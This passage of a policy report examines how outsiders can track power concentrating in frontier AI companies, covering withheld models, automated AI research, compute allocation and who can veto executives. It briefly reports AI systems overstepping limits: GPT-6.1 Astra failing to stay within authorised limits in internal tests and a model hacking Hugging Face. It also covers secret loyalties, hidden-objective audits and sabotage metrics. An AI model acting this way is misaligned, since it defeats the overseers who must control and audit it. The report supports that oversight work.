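All of these series can miss a developer's best model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 but held back Claude Mythos 5, so benchmarking organisations could not test Mythos 5 independently, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Even Fable 5's results did not always reflect that model alone, because an older model could answer when a prompt triggered safeguards. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. Similarly, Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, covered only 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

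An outsider can still set a lower limit on how long a developer has had a newer model than its customers have. The period starts on the earliest date the unreleased model is known to have existed, which may come from an announcement, a trial with selected users, or results that someone else publishes.

The best evidence of this kind came from METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) lists the unreleased models in METR's November report and the month each finished training. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) covers OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned.

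| Model | Earliest firm evidence | Outside access | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ended in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Training ended in August–September | Unreleased on 5 November | 1 month |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Training ended in September–October | Unreleased on 5 November | A few days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports of 28 September | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | 7 weeks |
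| GPT-6 Astra | Launch to selected organisations on 3 September | Paying users over the following days | A few days |

The codenames make these models hard to track, and Anthropic may since have released one of its three under another name. A launch date is a poor point to measure from because it marks only the last stage of a process that began inside the company, as the row for GPT-6 Astra shows.

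Multiplying a delay by the developer's own rate of progress converts it into points. Globaia reads from METR's chart that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. If staff have a model three months before customers do, the gap is about seven points at the newer rate and under four at the older one. Both figures use Anthropic's own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that this version includes internal benchmarks, so its points don't match Epoch's exactly.

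Leaving out unreleased models can hide a change in the pace of progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could see no acceleration except one jump, at Claude Mythos. The information card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) attributes the higher figure to the newer unreleased models in METR's data.

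A company's own index can also exaggerate its progress. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated from Anthropic's scores that the company had made more than eight months of progress in two. But it warned that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, and that Mythos may have been an unusually large model, which would make the jump temporary. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing trend.

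### What a month is worth

As Cotra argued, a fixed lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Progress at Anthropic has already sped up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. A monitor that reported only the lag in months could therefore miss a widening gap in capability.

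Reporting the lead only in points can also mislead, because the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends on how fast the follower improves. A seven-point lead amounts to six months if the follower gains 14 points a year, but only about three if it gains 29. Outsiders rarely know the follower's speed, so the safest course is to publish the lead in both points and months and state the speed used for the conversion.

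Whether all developers are speeding up also matters. When METR added other companies' models to its calculation, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, according to Globaia. Anthropic may have spent part of 2025 catching up to the frontier, which would make its growth less worrying. Or rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. A company that keeps growing faster than its rivals after overtaking them would be a stronger warning, especially if automated research is adding to its lead.

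### Caution or hoarding

A developer that holds a model back may be keeping an advantage for itself, but it may also be doing what safety researchers ask. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra able to find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself, and it restricts the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users. Few people would want OpenAI to release those abilities to everyone immediately. A developer may also hold a model back for publicity, or because a very large model costs too much to serve. The Decoder calls Anthropic's description of Mythos as "too dangerous" to release a publicity tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2.

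The length of a delay doesn't show why a developer held a model back, but how much it withheld is one useful sign. OpenAI sold a version of Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, so most customers still got the general improvement. A developer that withholds the whole model for months needs a broader justification.

Another consideration is whether the stated danger also limits the developer's own use. A developer that withholds a model for fear that outsiders will misuse it can consistently let its staff use it. But GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. That is dangerous inside a company too, so heavy internal use of the model would be hard to reconcile with the reason for shelving it. A precaution that slows the developer's own work is also more convincing than a statement. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent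 and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided to slow frontier development in August, after one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Knowing what ended the delay helps explain it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests with GPT-6.2 Astra. These changes fit the explanation that OpenAI delayed out of caution, though they don't establish that it had fixed the earlier model's fault. A release with no new safeguard, a few days after a rival's launch, would fit that explanation less well.

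Early access for independent parties is also a reassuring sign. Forethought recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This access let METR study the models, which is much less than letting others benefit from them.

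Sometimes a developer has both commercial and safety motives for withholding evidence, and the two can't be separated. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of its report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The redaction protects Anthropic's lead and, if he is right, public safety.

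Caution becomes a weaker reason for withholding a model as time passes. After Mythos appeared, the security company Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to need six months to get comparable capabilities, and it later shortened that estimate. Once rival or open-weight models can do the same damage, withholding a model protects the public much less, but its owner keeps any other advantages it brings. A developer that still refuses access at that point should have to give a new reason.

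## Tracking how much AI research a company has automated

A developer can withhold its best model from customers and still use it to build the next one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems already do much of the coding and some of the analysis, and the leading developers aim to automate the rest.

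Automating AI research could turn a small lead into a lasting one. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and automation lets it work twice as fast as a follower that has automated nothing. After a year, the follower would need another 15 months to reach the level the leader had attained by then.

Automation also removes employees who might refuse to work on a project, resign or tell the press. Chan and colleagues warn that if a company needs far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could pass to a handful of people with few checks on them.

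### Could a company gain power unseen?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that AI companies have the most to gain from automating the work of their researchers, who are their scarcest and most valuable workers. The company furthest ahead has the best systems for this and can therefore extend its lead, which creates a "winner takes all" dynamic. To protect its advantage, the company may then offer less to customers, and it might never release some systems. If improvement inside the company became explosive, power could accumulate there undetected and unconstrained, and this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

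Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders don't know much about internal deployment. Evidence that has appeared since then supports some parts of their argument better than others.

The winner-takes-all step requires rivals to automate more slowly than the leader, and nobody has shown that they do. The most detailed data come from Anthropic alone, and OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research.

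The evidence on whether companies will withdraw from the market is mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos 5 but released Fable 5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a company seeking investors has good reason to keep its customers.

To accumulate power undetected, a company would also have to avoid a conspicuous build-up of hardware. METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic partly supports the idea that this is possible. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Someone counting chips would therefore have missed most of the change. But Anthropic already had a vast stock of chips. Chan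 and colleagues also cite work arguing that compute and intellectual labour complement each other in frontier experiments, so extra artificial researchers achieve less if they have to wait for chips. It seems plausible that a company could speed up without buying noticeably more compute, but probably only if it already had plenty.

The premise about secrecy has the most support. According to KSL, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR detected the acceleration only because Anthropic invited it in.

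The law already covers some internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could cover more than a public release in most of them. California already requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but a company could comply with that rule while its control over AI kept growing.

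### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible each would be to collect. The last column of the table summarises who could supply the data.

| Metric | What it measures | Feasibility | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | How well AI does research tasks in tests | High | Companies; outside testers for models they can use |
| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Whoever runs the trial |
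| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage by AI that a company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Companies |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency and ability of AI to deceive, cheat or sabotage | High | Companies and outside testers |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | Moderate to high | Companies; partial outside estimates |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up | High | Companies |
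| 7. High-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | Companies |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Moderate | Companies |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-made work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Companies |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Companies |
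| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Companies; partly visible on LinkedIn |
| 12. Compute distribution | How much compute each activity uses | Moderate to high | Companies; rough outside estimates |
| 13. Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of research spending | High | Companies |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Companies |

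Chan and colleagues intend their metrics to track automation, the pace of progress and human oversight. They mention concentrated control as a possible consequence of automation, but warning of it is a different use of the metrics, and it changes which ones are most useful.

Research evaluations are the easiest to obtain from outside, but they measure what AI could automate, not what any particular company has automated. Permission lists bear more directly on control, because a company that lets AI systems start large training runs without approval removes a person who might have objected. Written permissions can still mislead, since a person may approve everything without looking.

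A fall in the number of researchers would be a serious sign of automation, but probably a late one. Researchers become more valuable while they still do the tasks that AI cannot, so a company might hire more of them until shortly before it needs far fewer. A rising capital share of research spending is ambiguous because it may only mean that chips have become more expensive.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of the sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would hide the differences between companies that a monitor of concentration needs to see. If one company doubled its automation while the others stayed the same, the total might rise only slightly.

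Chan and colleagues concede that most of the metrics register automation only after it has happened. The metrics could still give early warning of entrenchment if a company automates its research well before others lose the means to resist it.

### Where the compute goes

The distribution of compute deserves the closest attention because it can reveal a change that a count of chips would miss. Companies use compute to train models, run experiments and evaluate the results. They also use it for inference, which means running models, either for customers or for their own staff and research agents. Chan and colleagues suggest watching whether internal inference grows relative to external deployment, because growth of the whole company should raise both. A simple way to express this is

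ratio = compute for internal inference / compute for external inference

The following figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | Internal | External | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| The whole company doubles in size | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| The company shifts compute to its own work | 25 | 45 | 0.56 |
| Customers leave | 10 | 18 | 0.56 |

When the company shifts compute to its own work, total inference rises only from 60 to 70 units, or 17%. Anyone tracking only its hardware would see modest growth, even though internal use had risen two and a half times. A third of the increase in internal use came from capacity that used to serve customers, so it required no new chips.

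But the ratio also rises when customers leave and nothing changes inside the company, so a company should report the two quantities as well as the ratio. Efficiency gains can also distort the ratio. If engineers halved the compute needed to run research agents but not customers' models, the 25 units would fall to 12.5 and the ratio to 0.28, even though the agents did as much work as before.

Companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan capacity, so the remaining difficulty is labelling what each portion is used for. Software could tag the jobs on a computing cluster and sort the logs of internal agents. But companies would need to agree on the labels. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from many attempts at a task, and one company might count those attempts as training while another counts them as internal inference.

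Outsiders can make only rough estimates from what companies spend. Companies are reluctant to publish more detailed data because rivals could learn from it how large and productive their research is. In 2024, many stopped disclosing even how much compute they used for pre-training.

Anthropic has published some of the relevant data. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Neither figure gives the ratio of internal to external inference, and a single week could be atypical.

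### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

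By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and it had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic says the share of its AI R&D work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. That increase is too large to dismiss, but the figure has serious weaknesses. Anthropic derived it from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The percentage also does not separate routine tasks, such as tidying code, from decisions that set the company's direction, such as choosing the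 next experiment.

Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US database of occupations. A company could then report, for example, that AI writes most of its experiment code but rarely decides which experiment to run, and outsiders could compare companies task by task.

Figures from staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Employees told METR in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

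The share of code that AI writes can also give a false impression of speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

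overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold makes the company as a whole only about twice as fast. Employees can therefore feel 12 times as productive even if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, as METR estimates.

The same formula shows why a steady rise in automation could produce a sudden change. If the speed-up on automated tasks stays at 12, automating the first 10% of the work makes the company about 1.1 times as fast, but automating the last 10% takes the overall speed-up from 5.7 to 12. Chan and colleagues also argue that automating the last human bottleneck could transform the pace of research while barely changing the metrics.

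In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days' length under human direction. This claim describes what a system can do, not how much of OpenAI's research it does, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 26%. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's next goal is a model that can advance AI research by March 2028.

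### Has progress begun to sustain itself?

AI can speed up a company's research once without making it keep accelerating. Suppose AI doubles a company's pace, raising its yearly gain on a capability index from 15 points to 30. If it gains 30 again the following year, its progress is faster but steady. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement in AI would speed up the next one enough for the yearly gain to keep rising, without a matching increase in staff or compute.

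The evidence so far is consistent with AI greatly speeding up research while people remain essential. METR's interviews indicated that AI advances research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

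Even the size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR estimates that the underlying pace sped up by 1.3 to 3 times, a wider range than for benchmark scores alone. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR estimated 1.9. These estimates do not by themselves show an acceleration, because the first is a minimum and the pace could have been constant over those weeks.

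In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. It also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR discloses that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

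Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Chan and colleagues quote that policy's threshold for automated research as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. METR measured its doubling against a different period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the result does not establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

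### Productivity or control

A high level of automation does not by itself indicate that control is becoming concentrated. If every leading developer automates at a similar pace, sells models close to its best and still needs its researchers, then AI research has become more productive, but no one company has necessarily gained power over the rest. The added productivity may still be dangerous for other reasons.

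It would be worrying if one company's internal inference rose relative to its external inference, without a comparable rise at its rivals, and its capability lead then grew. It would be more serious if the company also withheld its best models from customers for longer, because it would then be turning compute into an advantage that others could neither buy nor match.

Evidence that people have a shrinking role in the research would add to the concern. For example, a company might let AI systems launch training runs or change production code without human approval, or its research staff might shrink while its output kept growing. A company in financial trouble also loses researchers, but its output would be unlikely to keep pace with its rivals'.

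The ratio can rise for innocent reasons, so the order of events matters. If customers leave first, the ratio rises even though the company is growing weaker. The rise is a warning if internal use grows first and the company then limits customers' access to free up capacity for research. A temporary rise before a product launch would be less worrying, provided the compute went back to customers afterwards.

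Anthropic shows some of these signs. Its automation has risen quickly, METR attributes most of the company's acceleration to that automation, and several of its best models were unreleased in early November. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads. No comparable index exists for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic is getting ahead of them or has only disclosed more.

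## Finding out who inside a company can direct its AI systems

Automating research could leave control of a company's AI systems with a handful of executives, and Forethought describes how they might extend that control. A chief executive who wants an exemption from security restrictions could argue that monitoring lowers productivity or creates legal liability. Executives also influence how the company divides its compute, so they could direct more of it to their own projects. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers, and some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions. Managers argue that this would harm productivity, and the system ends up following any legal instruction. A secret loyalty that an executive instilled in a system might remain when a government or army started using it.

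These scenarios involve AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought published them in 2025, but how freely executives can act already matters. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that few checks on the chief executives of AI companies work in practice. He gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says changed the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk likes.

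### What a monitor could check

The following table is based on safeguards, many of which Forethought recommends to prevent a coup. This report adapts them into early-warning indicators by having a monitor check whether each safeguard exists and whether it weakens over time.

| Concern | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted access | Who may use models without safeguards, and who must approve it | Executives keep access and no longer need approval |
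| Unwatched use | Whether the company logs executives' use, and who reviews the logs | An executive gets an exemption, or can dismiss the reviewer |
| Compute allocation | Who can reassign compute, and above what amount a second person must agree | Large projects that only executives can see |
| Staff replaced by AI | Whose instructions the research agents follow | One person can direct every stage of development |
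| Secret loyalties | Whether audits take place, who does them and what they may examine | The company stops the audits or cuts the auditors' access |

A shorter access list can mean that control is becoming more concentrated or that security is good, so it helps to know whether the people left on the list can act alone. Forethought suggests that companies could choose not to train models without safeguards. If they do train such models, they could provide access only through software that records their use, or require several people's permission to use them.

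Logs are of little use unless the reviewer can safely object to what they show. Executives have legitimate secrets, such as a planned acquisition, so a company is unlikely to let ordinary staff read their logs. A board committee could review them instead.

An executive could redirect some of a company's compute without outsiders noticing. One per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, and redirecting that much would not visibly change the company's totals. Davidson points out that authorised uses are the greater worry here, whereas people who fear that AI will escape human control look for unauthorised ones. He thinks monitoring all large uses of compute would help with both problems.

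### Auditing for secret loyalties

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether a model has hidden objectives. In April 2025, Forethought judged that the deception people could train into AI systems was still basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could easily give a prominent model a secret loyalty without others noticing. It expected secret loyalties to become more sophisticated and detection to improve.

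Early research suggests that auditors need to do more than query a model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to look for worrying behaviour. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and a company's future systems may be harder to examine.

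Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. It prefers independent auditors, since a company's own staff have a conflict of interest. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, an internal team could do the full audit and outsiders a more limited one. The audits should include models that the company uses only internally, because checking a system when a government buys it may be too late.

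Even with good access, auditors may fail if the company's AI is much more capable than theirs. Davidson suggests that two companies that trained their systems separately could have those systems audit each other, because a secret loyalty in one would give little reason to expect a matching loyalty in the other. This works only while a second company's AI is close enough to the leader's in capability, so a growing lead also makes audits less reliable.

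An outsider can record when each audit took place, who did it, who paid, what the auditors could examine and whether they were free to publish. Companies' current commitments on publication are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic did promise roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

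A simpler check shows whether anyone has altered a model since its audit. The company computes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if the model changes, and stores copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If a fingerprint computed later doesn't match the stored copies, someone has changed the model, but the check doesn't show who or why.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

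Formal control is easier to observe from outside because companies describe much of it in charters, share filings and agreements with regulators. Investors already study who chooses the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and how many votes each share carries, and a monitor can use the same measures.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the business under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware News (2025) reports that the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also holds ordinary shares, so it gains when the company's value rises.

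Safety decisions at OpenAI have extra protection. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, notes in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the Foundation can halt a model's release. In a later update (2026), the group says the most important concession is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The effect of this rule depends heavily on who classifies a decision as one about safety.

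On paper, OpenAI therefore has two boards, one of which can overrule the other. But Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reported that all the Foundation's directors at the time would also sit on the company's board, to avoid fragmented governance. Directors who serve on both would review their own decisions. Whenever the membership changes, a monitor should count the people on the boards and how many serve on both.

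Anthropic has a trust with five trustees, whose role it describes as selecting directors and advising the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says these shares let them elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, which is a majority. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions. This notice does not give them a veto, so trustees who object would have to work through the directors they elected.

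Anthropic's founders may soon have more formal power over the company. Weinberg and Pau reported in The Information (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, 2026) that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes for chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders. Two unnamed sources told them the shares were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. That could protect Anthropic's mission from investors who want faster profits, but it would also weaken a group that might object to the founders' decisions. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering, and a public version would have to describe each share class's voting rights.

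Meta already has such shares. According to its annual reports, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Suppose one person owns all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction f of all shares. That person can outvote everyone else if

10f > 1 − f

which is true whenever f exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Meta's directors could formally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then vote to replace them. At Anthropic, a board majority chosen by the trustees would limit what founders could do with extra votes. A monitor would therefore want to know who can change the Trust's powers, and whether the founders' extra votes would count towards such a change.

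### Promises that companies withdraw

A published promise restricts what executives can do without explaining themselves. When a company weakens one, a monitor should log the date, the old and new wording, the reasons given and any major decision the company was facing.

Stelling and colleagues give examples from two companies. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might show unredacted versions of its publications to vetted outside testers. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in its account of how it governs risk. In the next version, it referred instead to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell which body was responsible. Neither company clearly justified these changes. A company may still improve its practice while simplifying its public documents.

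Anthropic made a more consequential change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version committed the company to pause training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons extensively in public, and they cite the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment.

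Even if the reasons are good, the change moves a decision from a published rule to the judgement of a few executives. It also makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its capability lead. If the November figures reflect a real lead, a monitor could reasonably ask whether Anthropic considers it significant. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which can leave out a lot, as METR found with the August report.

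California law can also give companies a reason to promise less. A large developer may be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety policy, so it may remove firm commitments even if nobody inside is trying to gain control.

### Three questions and two clocks

These scattered documents rarely make clear who could stop a particular decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

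1. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens if AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

An acceptable answer would name a person, give a date and include a number that others can measure. It would also describe a power to stop and say whether anyone has used or tested it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact".

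They designed the questions to keep people in control of AI, but the answers would also show whether control is passing to fewer people. The most useful document for detecting this would be their proposed governance map, which would list who has the power to stop each major action, who can override them and who must be told about the override. By comparing successive maps, a monitor could see powers move from one person to another.

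They also propose a decision register, which would show how people use those powers. Before acting on a major decision, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal, who decided and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that withheld the challengers' names to protect junior staff. Each AI agent would also have an entry, with a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. The register would therefore show if one executive came to own most of a company's research agents.

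The two clocks are published durations. The first is the time from the start of a model's training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined in advance. Suppose a review takes four months and begins when a model is finished, just as work starts on the next one. If the next model takes six months to build, the company has the review's results two months before that model is ready. If automation cuts the building time to three months, the next model is ready a month before the review ends.

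Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step. They do not treat any ratio between the clocks as a safe limit. The clocks matter for concentration because people without time to examine a proposal can do little more than approve it, which leaves the real decision to whoever made it.

A company could publish its map, register and clocks without waiting for a law or for its rivals. But it would keep its own records until an independent supervisor existed, and it could define a major decision so narrowly that it left important ones out of the register. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have a stake in the idea.

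They write that they know of no laboratory that has described who outside the company can stop anything it does. Formally, the OpenAI Foundation can stop a model's release. Whether it counts as outside the company depends on how many of its directors also sit on the company's board.

### Counting the people who must agree

With a governance map, an analyst could count the independent people whose consent a company needs for its most important acts. The count includes the chief executive and anyone else with a veto whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone. Someone with several vetoes counts once. The count is an illustration rather than an established measure, and the following example is invented.

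| Act | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the largest training run | Chief executive, chief scientist, chair of the board's safety committee | Chief executive, chief scientist | Chief executive |
| Reassign a tenth of the compute | Chief executive, chief scientist | Chief executive, chief scientist | Chief executive |
| Use a model without safeguards | Chief executive, head of security, outside auditor | Chief executive, head of security | Chief executive |
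| Change the rules a model must follow | Chief executive, chair of the board's safety committee, trustee | Chief executive, chair of the board's safety committee | Chief executive, chair of the board's safety committee |
| **Different people needed** | **6** | **4** | **2** |

In the first year, the auditor's contract ends, the trustee becomes an adviser, and the safety committee stops approving training runs because they have become too frequent. In the second year, the chief scientist leaves and the chief executive takes over the role. The chief executive also gains the power to dismiss the head of security, who therefore no longer counts as independent. Together, these changes remove four of the six people who could have objected, though each could have an innocent explanation and would seem minor in a press release.

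The total can still make control look more widely shared than it is. After two years the total is two, yet the chief executive can perform three of the four acts alone. A monitor should therefore also report the smallest number of people needed for any single act, which in this example stays at two for the first year and then falls to one.

The count also gives an unused veto the same weight as one used regularly. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They suggest that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of refusals. Even that number can miss some of a veto's effect, because staff who expect a refusal may improve a proposal before submitting it.

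People without a formal veto can have more influence than those who have one. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A count of formal consents would have included the directors but not the employees. If AI systems replaced those employees, the company would lose this informal check, but the count would stay the same. It would therefore help to record how many people must carry out each act, as well as how many must approve it.

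Someone with enough technical access might also bypass the approvals. Forethought recommends that a designated team try, under realistic conditions, to gain unauthorised access to models without safeguards. The same team could attempt all four acts without the required consents. If it succeeded, anyone with the same access could bypass the approvals on the governance map.

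## Judging how far governments and customers depend on one supplier

A chief executive who can't be overruled by anyone inside the company may still have to listen to customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. Customers lose this influence as leaving becomes harder. A customer depends on a supplier to the extent that it could not carry on without that supplier. Its switching cost is the money, time and quality of work it would lose by moving to another supplier.

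### How use turns into control

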